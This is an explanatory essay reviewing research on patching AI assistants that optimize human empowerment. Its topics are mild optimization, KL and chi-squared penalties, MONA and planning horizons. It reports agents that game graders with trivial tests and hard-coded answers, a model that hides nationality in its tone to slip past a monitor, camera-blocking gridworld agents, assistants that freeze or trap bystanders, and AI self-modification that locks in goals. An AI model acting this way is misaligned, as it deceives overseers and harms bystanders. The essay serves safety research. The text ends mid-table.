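AI developers already use something similar to the trusted distribution. When they train a language model to score well with human raters, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model they started with. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes each output than the base model did, averaged over the new model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its trusted distribution.

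A quantilizer limits how much the probability of each action can increase relative to the base model, whereas a KL penalty limits only an average across actions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how much this difference can matter. Suppose the base model produces an output with a mistaken score of 1,000 once in a million attempts. Training that raises this to once in 100 adds about 10 points to the average score and only about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. If an output with a mistaken score of a million occurs once in a trillion attempts, raising that to once in 100,000 also adds about 10 points, but adds less than 0.0002 nats.

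Errors like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as they get larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, the measured score can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero and the true value ends up no better than the base model's. Satisficing, here choosing at random among outputs above a very high threshold, fails in the same way under slightly stronger conditions. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, both methods can produce real improvements.

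The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They searched for inputs that one model overrated, and found that using the best one 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Human empowerment also has some natural protection against extreme scores, since a correct score of 1,000 bits would require 2^1000 distinguishable outcomes. A learned estimate of empowerment could still be wildly wrong, unless the designer limited its range.

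*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that bounding the scores would not solve. A base model imitates people, and in a new situation a careful imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take. An optimizer can make those actions much more likely while staying close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that in an idealized version of this setting, after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy gets a nearly maximal score with only a small KL divergence from the base model. The size of this divergence does not depend directly on the amount of training data. With more data, the events that are still new become more complex, but extremely slowly.

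In an experiment testing part of the argument, a language model played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student replied cheerfully. Its KL budget for a whole conversation was 10 or 20 nats. The model learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, it used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which staying silent added very little KL divergence. Another language model preferred the original teacher in 89% of comparisons.

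Both budgets allowed much more optimization than a typical quantilizer does. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a quantilizer with q of about 1 in 22,000. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about milder settings, but it shows that a model can comply with a distance penalty and still behave in a way its designers would not expect from a human teacher.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks for help. If one of the plausible models is correct, an AI that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the real human. They replace the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues accept that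 this caution could limit a superhuman system.

### Better ways to measure closeness

The most encouraging results come from measuring closeness differently. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from scores that track the true goal under ordinary behaviour but stop tracking it under optimization. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good guide to commuting time when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved faster while everyone else waited.

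Laidlaw and colleagues penalize chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster than KL when a policy does something the base policy rarely does. They apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes there. A glucose controller that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. The transfer by five unusual emails is similar.

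They prove a lower bound on the true improvement, measured in standard deviations of ordinary behaviour:

true improvement ≥ (score improvement − √((1 − r²) × divergence)) ÷ r

Here r is the correlation between the score and the true goal under the base policy. Suppose r = 0.8, scores follow a bell curve, and the assistant makes a single decision by quantilizing, so its chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. With q = 0.5, the average score rises by 0.80 standard deviations, and the true value rises by at least 0.25. With q = 0.1, the optimization is already slightly too strong to guarantee any rise in true value. With q = 0.01, the true value could fall by several standard deviations. A designer who knows only the correlation and wants a guarantee can therefore use only very mild optimization, even with a fairly good score.

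Their experiments went better than this worst case. Higher numbers are better in each row of the table, which leaves out their language-model experiment.

| Task | Base policy | Maximizing the flawed score | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Training on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
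| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The new penalty prevented the collapse in every task and achieved most of the available improvement in three of them. However, these results use the penalty weight that did best on the true goal for each method, and a designer who couldn't measure the true goal would have to choose the weight some other way.

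Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go a step further by training a policy against the worst true goal that has the assumed correlation with the score. In five environments, their policies did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But a correlation under the base policy gives no information about situations that policy never reaches, and there the worst case is unlimited. Both guarantees therefore cover only policies that stay within the situations the base policy reaches. An assistant that stayed strictly within them would avoid many unblocked strategies, along with the second corridor that nobody had thought of.

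Subtracting a penalty from the score to keep an AI close to the original action distribution does not always produce a quantilizer. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains that an AI maximizing this combined objective may still settle on one action, which may contain all of the hidden harm. If that action was originally rare, chi-squared divergence penalizes it heavily, but a penalty based only on the logarithm of its original probability is much smaller.

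### Do trained models pursue their score?

These rules require a system that has a score and a designer who can set how hard it searches, but a trained neural network has no setting for q. A proponent of risk-averse AI, replying to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, said that training a quantilizer is an open problem. It is also unclear to what extent ordinary training produces a maximizer that needs to be made milder.

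Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an AI with reward mostly doesn't produce a reward optimizer. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without the reward. An AI trained to fetch pizza might want pizza, or might have habits that usually lead to pizza. In his view, reward strengthens whatever in the network led to it, and that need not make the network care about reward. A later note limits the essay to a common family of training methods that adjust the network's behaviour directly, without having it plan using a model of the world.

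If Turner is right, a patched assistant would not automatically look for the next loophole when its options grow after training. It would do whatever training had strengthened, so a new harmful option might go unused. This weakens the combination of premises 1 and 4. The problem remains during training, which strengthens any unblocked strategy that the model happens to try and that scores well. Turner accepts that models find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. He regards this as different from wanting reward, though the difference matters to the bystander only if it changes what the assistant does next.

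Critics reply that this kind of training could also produce a model that plans how to get reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a test for this. A reward-seeking model should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. But a model that adopts a programming style after learning that graders like it may be doing so because it has inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents that gave the grader one preference and users or developers another, and observed whose preference each model followed.

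They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is evidence against a strong form of Turner's claim, at least for this kind of training, because the models' behaviour increasingly depended on what they believed would earn reward. The result suggests that a developer cannot count on trained models to stay indifferent to their scores, though it does not show that o3 searched for the highest possible reward or that safety training would fail to reverse the trend.

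Patching would be harder with a reward-seeking model. It could use its knowledge of the grader to work out which behaviour a new penalty misses, without first stumbling on that behaviour in training. A mild rule for choosing among the model's suggestions would still limit how often the best-scoring one was chosen, but not how many of the suggestions were attempts to exploit the grader, so the trusted distribution would have to come from a model that doesn't tend to make such attempts.

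### Penalties in a mild optimizer

Mildness and penalties work better together than either does alone. One example is the human assistant who does each of the four harmful things once in 1,000 decisions and otherwise unlocks doors. Adding the penalties one at a time gives the following chances of harm.

| Penalties in place | Maximizer | Soft choice, β = 1, no trusted distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
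|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| Freezing | 100% | 95% | 30% |
| Freezing, boxes | 100% | 91% | 20% |
| Freezing, boxes, talking | 100% | 82% | 10% |
| All four | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The maximizer gets no safer until the last penalty, because each earlier penalty only moves it to the next harmful option. Every penalty makes the quantilizer safer by the same amount, because when a penalty removes an option from its top 1%, the replacement comes from just below the cutoff, where ordinary behaviour is common.

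Mild optimization also makes an AI less likely to find flaws in the penalties themselves. Arbital points out that an AI told to minimize its impact might look for bizarre ways to push the measured impact ever closer to zero, and so find a flaw in the measure. A mild optimizer would stop once the measured impact was fairly low.

Quantilizing and penalties suit different harms. Quantilizing keeps harms rare if people almost never cause them, even harms nobody has imagined. Penalties are then mainly needed for the harmful things people do fairly often, such as reserving too many rooms, which are the easiest to list because people have seen them before. This makes the variety premise much less damaging, but only while q is large compared with how often people cause the unlisted harms. A harm with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 has at most a 1% chance of happening at q = 0.01, but could become certain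 at q = 0.0001. If a designer lowers q to get more out of the assistant, the penalties have to cover rarer and less familiar harms.

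## Bounded horizons as a reply

A designer can also limit how far ahead an assistant looks. Many ways of gaining unwanted influence take a long time to work. To get the colleague transferred, for example, an assistant might have to win over managers and wait weeks before the corridor clears. An assistant that values only what happens in the next few steps has no reason to start, so the designer doesn't need to foresee the transfer or write a penalty for it.

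### Three horizons

The word "horizon" can refer to three different spans, and shortening one of them leaves the other two as they were.

- The measuring horizon is H in the formula for empowerment, the number of steps between a person's actions and the state they might influence.
- The planning horizon is the span over which the assistant adds up its score when it compares courses of action.
- The training horizon is the span over which training gives an action credit for later rewards.

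Suppose H is 3, but the assistant adds up the user's empowerment over the next 1,000 steps. Each score covers only three steps, but the transfer is still worthwhile because it would raise hundreds of later scores. So a short H does not stop slow plans by itself. By contrast, an assistant with H = 1,000 that plans only one step ahead will take any single action that opens up distant options for the user, but it won't carry out a plan of several actions unless each one raises the score.

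Heitzig and Potham use a separate discount factor for each of these two horizons. One reduces the value of goals that take a person a long time to attain, and the other sets how much weight the assistant gives to people's power at later times. They want the assistant to consider later times because their objective is long-term human power.

A short training horizon does not guarantee short plans either. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that language models learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. A model could similarly pick up long-term strategies from human writing, even if its later training rewarded each action separately.

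### What discounting removes and what it leaves

The usual way to shorten a planning horizon is to discount, which multiplies a gain's value by a fixed factor for each step of delay. At 0.9 a step, a gain 50 steps away keeps 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of its value, so it would have to be about 194 times as large as an immediate gain to count equally. At 0.99 a step, the same gain keeps about 61%. The alternative is a hard cutoff, which counts every gain in full up to some step and ignores everything after it.

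In the corridor example, removing the colleague raises the user's empowerment by 1 bit, and a polite request that works nine times in ten raises it by 0.8 bits. Suppose the assistant can try only one of these approaches, and they take different numbers of steps to start working. The table shows the total of the extra bits over all steps.

| Approach | Delay | 1,000 steps, no discount | Discount of 0.9 | Cutoff after 5 steps |
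|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the colleague to stand elsewhere | 1 step | 799 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Lock him in a cupboard | 2 steps | 998 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Frighten him off with a rumor of layoffs | 10 steps | 990 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Get him transferred | 50 steps | 950 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Have a second corridor built | 50 steps | 950 | 0.05 | 0 |

Both short horizons make the transfer nearly worthless, and the same would be true of slowly gathering money, access or trust. This is an advantage over penalties, since one setting covers a family of slow strategies. With the cutoff at five steps, the assistant even chooses the polite request, because asking works one step sooner than the cupboard. But that result is fragile, since the assistant chooses the cupboard again if the cutoff comes after seven steps.

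A short horizon does little to prevent harm that takes effect immediately, including immediate persuasion and pressure. All four harmful options in the five-option example (freezing the bystander, blocking them with boxes, lying to them and reserving every route) could take effect within a few steps. Discounting also increases the relative advantage of quick, crude harms over slow, mild ones, although crude harms are easier to notice. For example, the cupboard scores 998 and the transfer 950 without a discount, compared with 8.1 and 0.05 with one.

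A short horizon excludes the second corridor as well as the transfer. Losing the corridor matters because a good harmless option reduces the number of penalties a designer needs. If the best harmless options take too long to arrange, the quick harmful ones rank highest.

The growth premise also applies to horizons. A more capable assistant might do in five steps what used to take 50, by sending all its emails at once or by finding the one manager whose signature is enough. A horizon that excluded the transfer for one system could then include it for the next.

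### What a short horizon hides

Losses can also come late. Suppose the user can reach four rooms, which gives them 2 bits of empowerment, and will keep that access indefinitely. The assistant could copy a master key that opens eight rooms, which would give the user 3 bits. After three steps, security notices, escorts the user out of the building and cancels their pass for good. The user then has no influence over where they end up, so their empowerment is zero.

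An assistant that measures the user's empowerment once, at H = 3, finds a gain from 2 bits to 3 and no loss. Some gridworld experiments with assistants have used this value of H. Adding up the score over three steps still favors the key, which gives 9 bits in total, while leaving things alone gives 6. The loss first outweighs the gain at the fifth step, when the key's total is still 9 bits and the total for leaving things alone reaches 10.

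With a discount of 0.9, the assistant leaves the key alone, because copying it scores 8.1 and leaving it scores 20. But if security took 50 steps to notice, copying the key would score 29.8 against 20, and the assistant would copy it. Discounting shrinks distant losses as well as distant gains, so the assistant gives little weight to harm that arrives late. This is a serious defect in a human-empowerment objective, which is meant to prevent lasting disempowerment.

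Lengthening the planning horizon fixes the master key problem but again gives the assistant a reason to have the colleague transferred. A designer might try counting losses over a long span and gains over a short one, but the assistant would then have a long-term reason to guard against anyone who might someday reduce the user's power. That could justify much of the same slow accumulation.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

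Farquhar and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, propose a way around this dilemma. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), shortens the training horizon and gets its foresight from an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA give an action credit for different things:

ordinary credit = reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA credit = reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

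The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing how things turn out. An overseer who knows how security treats copied keys can disapprove of copying one, even though the loss comes later. The overseer can approve an email proposing a second corridor long before anyone builds it.

Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as a response to the limits of patching. They argue that patching works only if people can notice the bad behaviour, fix it without breaking the system, and replace the running system with the fixed one before serious damage occurs. MONA is meant to remove the need to notice the bad behaviour, at least for multi-step schemes.

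Their example is an AI that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner checks outgoing code, and ordinary training against the scanner might teach the AI to compress the code so that it gets through, which is a nearest unblocked strategy. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless it looks useful to the overseer, even if the overseer never thought of compression as a danger.

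The MONA paper also proves, for a simplified model of training, that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result and the two rewards for the current step. One of those rewards is the overseer's approval, so the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about what it is doing now.

### What the experiments found

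In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

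Another experiment used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model first summarized the application, with a penalty for referring to nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

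The ordinary agent scored close to the maximum, and the monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

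The penalty probably didn't cause the ordinary agent's trick. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training over several steps can produce hidden strategies than that penalties cause models to hide their strategies.

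The third experiment varied the horizon directly. In a 4×4 gridworld, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. With good approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the intended task, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some intermediate horizon worked even with a lot of noise.

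In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the horizon could safely be longer when it needed more boxes. The designer of a real assistant won't know how many steps the shortest harmful plan takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative guess. They also started one agent with a policy that always cheated, and training with MONA stopped the cheating. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives rather than only keeping it from discovering the trick.

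### What the overseer has to supply

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, unchanging model decide from each summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence that model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. A forecast can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would do, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

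For a human-empowerment assistant, this rules out the most obvious basis for approval, measuring the user's empowerment a month later, because that would again reward any scheme that raised measured empowerment. The overseer has to judge in advance which actions will lead to influence worth having. MONA therefore brings back much of the human judgment that empowerment objectives were supposed to replace, though the overseer applies it to one action at a time and doesn't have to state it as a formula.

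MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote code that checked for each expected test and returned the stored answer. MONA relied on an ordinary penalty on long programs to make this unrewarding. In *MONA*, their blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single steps are easier to evaluate and usually less dangerous, because the designer can keep each step small. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable assistant, which might get the colleague transferred with one well-chosen message.

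The main drawback is lower performance, because an assistant that could learn only the plans its overseer understands would miss other good plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, and MONA would probably not have taught it. But they prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each position, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as that expert, whereas an agent that imitates the expert can at best match them. Even so, in early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to justify the loss in performance.

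In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested MONA with an imperfect overseer in the camera gridworld. In Farquhar and colleagues' released data, agents cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training, while agents trained using MONA with ideal approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath replaced the ideal approval with a score computed from two simple classifiers, the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of cheating. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

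This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. More training might have made the agent competent or taught it to block the camera. The classifiers also had to learn from examples of cheating that someone had already identified, so this version loses part of MONA's advantage over patching.

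### Caring only about the present

Max Harms arrived at a short horizon for a different reason. When he extended his measure of power over time in 2024, he first gave every moment equal weight. This made the AI reluctant to shut down, and it also meant that the AI might never stop acting on an early order. If turning everything into paperclips was the best way to empower the person who asked for it on the first day, the AI would still favor making paperclips after that person had changed their mind.

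Harms therefore suggested weighting each moment by the AI's estimate of the chance that it is the present. An AI that can see a clock would then care almost entirely about its principal's power now. He thought this might go too far and that spreading some weight over nearby moments might work better. He hoped this would make the AI check with its principal, but called that hope wishful thinking.

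Harms's proposal mainly limits whose wishes count, and does less to limit how far ahead the AI plans. A person can care today about what happens in 50 years, and the formula includes such outcomes. If today's principal asks for something that takes decades, the AI has a reason to plan for decades. The proposal would stop an AI from hoarding resources for its principal's future selves, but it would not rule out slow ways of getting what the principal wants now.

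A reader objected that such an AI would have an incentive to modify itself. At any moment it cares about the principal as they are at that moment, so its goals will shift as the principal changes. By its current goals that shift is a change for the worse, so the AI might alter itself to keep serving the principal as they are today forever. The principal would then lose the ability to change their mind, which is much the same problem Harms was trying to solve.

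Harms first answered from his intuitive idea of corrigibility, under which an AI that noticed this feature of its design would point it out and ask whether it was a flaw. If the principal already knew about it, the AI would leave it alone. He thought the formula's result depends on what the principal's action conveys. The AI won't lock anything in if the action shows that the principal wants it to keep responding to their later self, but it will if the action shows that the principal wants today's wishes to prevail over all later ones.

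The AI might misread an ordinary order, because the formula counts an action as evidence of the values behind it. Harms conceded that this would be a problem if almost everyone who might say "make paperclips" cared about nothing else, since the AI could then take a routine order as a request to lock itself in. The reader accepted his answer on self-modification but still doubted that developers could train a competitive AI with only short-term goals. Harms has since discarded the formula, so his answer now depends mainly on the intuition.

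This objection applies less to MONA, because its training gives no credit for anything that happens after the current step, however much today's user cares about it. Locking in a goal would be rewarded only if the overseer approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues still think it is reasonable to worry about this danger, since a model's goals may differ from what its training rewarded. A model with long-term goals of its own could use a single step to commit its future selves to them.

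## What tests with weak assistants show

The experiments on language-model judges, mild optimizers and short horizons used systems trained for goals other than empowerment, such as pleasing users or passing tests. A few teams have trained assistants to increase a person's power, but all of these assistants were weak. Most could choose among only a handful of actions, and one did not search for a higher score.

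### From trapped walkers to a cooking game

Du and colleagues tested their block-moving helper on a simulated person boxed in by four blocks at the center of a grid. The helper estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. In 100 trials with randomly placed goals, the person always reached the goal, taking 4.8 steps on average. With a helper that guessed the goal from two candidates, the person took only 2.6 steps, as long as one candidate was right. When neither was right, the person reached the goal only 55% of the time.

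That calculation was too slow for the spacecraft game, so the copilot's bonus there measured how widely the craft's final position varied over 10 random simulated flights, which is only a rough stand-in for empowerment. Twenty people landed on 33% of attempts with this copilot and on 17% with one trained without the bonus. After the researchers corrected for the number of survey questions, participants did not report a significantly greater sense of control with the copilot trained on the bonus.

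In the cooking game in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the helper's partner was a program that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the paper's method, compared with 69 when the helper acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer its partner's reward. The gains in two other kitchens were smaller. The paper warns that a helper able to restrict what it observes might exploit its score by doing so, but the experiments did not test this.

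Heitzig and Potham ran a small test of their measure of power in 2025. In all five training runs, a robot in a grid world fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped out of the person's way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The grid contained nobody else, so the robot could not have raised its score by harming a bystander. These early tests are good evidence that empowerment objectives can produce useful help, but they were very unlikely to reveal the harms that designers would want to penalize.

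### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues had their coding assistant write the predictable parts of a program because they reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing them.

To build training examples, they cut a finished program at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely each possible continuation was. They then kept the longest continuation that satisfied

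−log2 (probability of the continuation) < η

where η is a threshold that the researchers choose. At η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability of at least about 80%. Suppose the model gives the next five pieces of text probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The first four together have a probability of 0.84, and adding the fifth lowers it to 0.50, so the example ends after the fourth.

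The method is only loosely linked to empowerment. The information that a person's next action carries about the future cannot exceed the uncertainty about that action, and the formula estimates this uncertainty from a single sample. The method never measures how much influence the programmer has after accepting a suggestion. The assistant also learns by imitating the selected text, so it doesn't search for the suggestions that score highest. A system trained to search for long, predictable text might write the same comment line over and over.

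The assistant is also limited to proposing text to add at the end of the program, and the programmer accepts or rejects each proposal.

In the user study, 18 participants each worked on one of two programming problems. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same small model without the special training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. In the study, η was 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as about 6%.

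Ellis and colleagues reported at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that 14 of 18 participants (78%) preferred the empowerment assistant. The one-sided p-value was 0.015, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. The empowerment assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 compared with 21. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from it than from the other assistant.

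In a larger test, a language model played the programmer on 554 problems. It solved 17.6% of them with the empowerment version of one assistant, and 7.0% with the best of the other versions tested. The method evidently produces a more restrained and more useful assistant. But we can learn little about patching from this result, because the assistant had no penalties to get around and no training that would have rewarded getting around them.

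### Adding a bystander

The most relevant evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who put a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, and when one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error over about 1.25 million steps. One version earns reward for the user's effective empowerment with H = 3 and cannot see anyone's goal. Another earns reward for helping the user reach an inferred goal, although an appendix says this version can observe the user's goal directly.

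The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and trained both versions on all 400. They compared the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode with what it would be if the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
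|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm bystanders slightly would score 50%. The 43% and 56% in the empowerment column therefore do not show that the assistant tends to harm bystanders. They also do not show that it is harmless, because they do not measure the size of the losses.

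Comparing with a random assistant is also a problem, because one that can freeze people presumably does so now and then. The bystander's influence in the last row may already have been low with the random assistant, which would make 27% look better than it is. A comparison with no assistant would avoid this.

The program that estimates empowerment also simplifies the definition. It has a person take one random action, lets everyone move at random for the remaining two steps, and measures how much the first action reveals about where the person ends up. Because the program assumes that the assistant will move at random, its estimate doesn't reflect a plan to block the bystander until the assistant has started to carry it out.

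### How the bystanders lost influence

Yang and colleagues examined some of the layouts where bystanders lost the most and found a different cause for each set of abilities.

- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened under the empowerment objective but not under goal inference.
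- An assistant that could also pull moved boxes away from the sides of the grid, which left a narrow gap, and stood in the gap until the user came that way. Repeated training runs did not always produce this.
- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander shut in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there. The loss was worse under goal inference, since the empowerment objective gives at least some value to the user's being able to enter that corner.
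- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. This was mainly a problem under goal inference.

In the trapped bystander case, whether the assistant's behaviour counts as harmful depends on the baseline. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so leaving the box in place counts as a loss relative to that baseline. Several of the impact penalties use doing nothing as the baseline, and under those, leaving the box in place would count as harmless.

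None of these assistants had harming the bystander as a goal. Their score did not include the bystander's influence, and they sacrificed it when that helped the user or when protecting it brought no reward. This supports premise 3 of the argument, that the measure does not separate wanted from unwanted influence.

But greater ability did not always make things worse. Under the empowerment objective, the rate fell significantly, from 56% to 31%, when the assistant became able to move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that this gave it more ways to help the user without involving the bystander. That explanation fits the condition for a successful patch, which is easier to meet when the best harmless option improves. The further fall to 27% is small enough to be due to chance.

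This experiment expanded only the set of available actions and kept the amount of training the same. A strong optimizer also searches more reliably, which the experiment did not test. The goal-inferring assistants give reason for caution, because a single new ability raised their rate from 58% to 96%.

### Why freezing was less tempting

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the difference arises because a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's route, and freezing the bystander removes it. The empowerment score is already calculated as if the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using that score would have less reason to stop those movements.

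This is probably not the whole explanation, because a bystander who moves at random still gets in the user's way sometimes. Other actions may have been worth more. If the user can step in any of four directions or stay put, a single step gives log2 5 = 2.32 bits. A bystander who steps into one particular neighbouring square one time in five lowers this to 2.17 bits. Freezing the bystander would recover about 0.16 bits, while moving a box off one of those squares would recover 0.40.

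In the corridor example, removing the colleague was worth a full bit because everyone had to use the same corridor. The assistant's restraint in the grid may therefore depend on having space to walk around people. It may also depend on the crude model of the bystander. A more capable assistant could predict when a bystander was about to block the user, and freezing the bystander would be worth more at those moments.

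### The one patch

Yang and colleagues tried one repair, adding the bystander's effective empowerment to the user's with equal weight. They tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts (96%), so the lower rates in the main experiment do not hold in every small world.

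The repaired assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the other 48%. The bystander also reached more goals, which suggests that the extra influence was useful. The user reached fewer goals, but in at least one layout both people still did better than with a random assistant.

It isn't entirely clear how well the patch worked, because the paper does not specify the baseline for "no significant effect". If the baseline is a random assistant, the patch removed the harm in the 48% of cases as well. If it is the unpatched assistant, the harm remained in nearly half of the cases.

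This patch also differs from the kind the argument criticizes, because it changes the measure to include someone it had left out and so covers blocking, trapping and freezing at once. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right weights, and that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions each of them can take. They didn't check whether the patched assistant found a new way to cause harm, for example to a second bystander whom the new objective left out.

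### Compared with the agents of late 2026

The assistants in Yang and colleagues' tests trained for about three minutes on one graphics card and moved boxes among 25 squares. The copilot in the spacecraft game had six possible actions. Ellis and colleagues used language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, to complete short stretches of code.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could run commands on a computer. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, solved 102 selected tasks honestly in 93% of attempts. When asked to pass the original automatic graders without doing the work, it did so 70% of the time, without seeing their code. Developers have released stronger models since. An agent like this has too many possible actions for anyone to list, so the variety premise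 is much more plausible for it than for anything in the grid.

Researchers are also starting to use empowerment objectives in richer environments. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximize their own empowerment by seeking states from which they could carry out many skills. In Crafter, a survival game, the agents built a house, although their objective didn't mention houses. The result concerns an agent's own power rather than a human's, but it shows that with better training methods and more to do, the same kind of score can produce long, useful strategies that its designers never specified. Harmful strategies could presumably arise in the same way.

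### Patches tested on stronger systems

No published experiment appears to have tested the argument's central claim by patching an assistant trained to empower people, making it stronger, and patching it again. Some recent studies of language models test parts of the claim using scores other than human empowerment.

In the closest test, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model, attack automatic graders and repair them for up to 15 rounds. The attacker could read the grader's code, and each repair had to leave honest solutions passing. They then tested the repaired graders against stronger models. The table shows the percentage of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

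| State of the graders | Cheating, code hidden | Cheating, code visible | Honest work |
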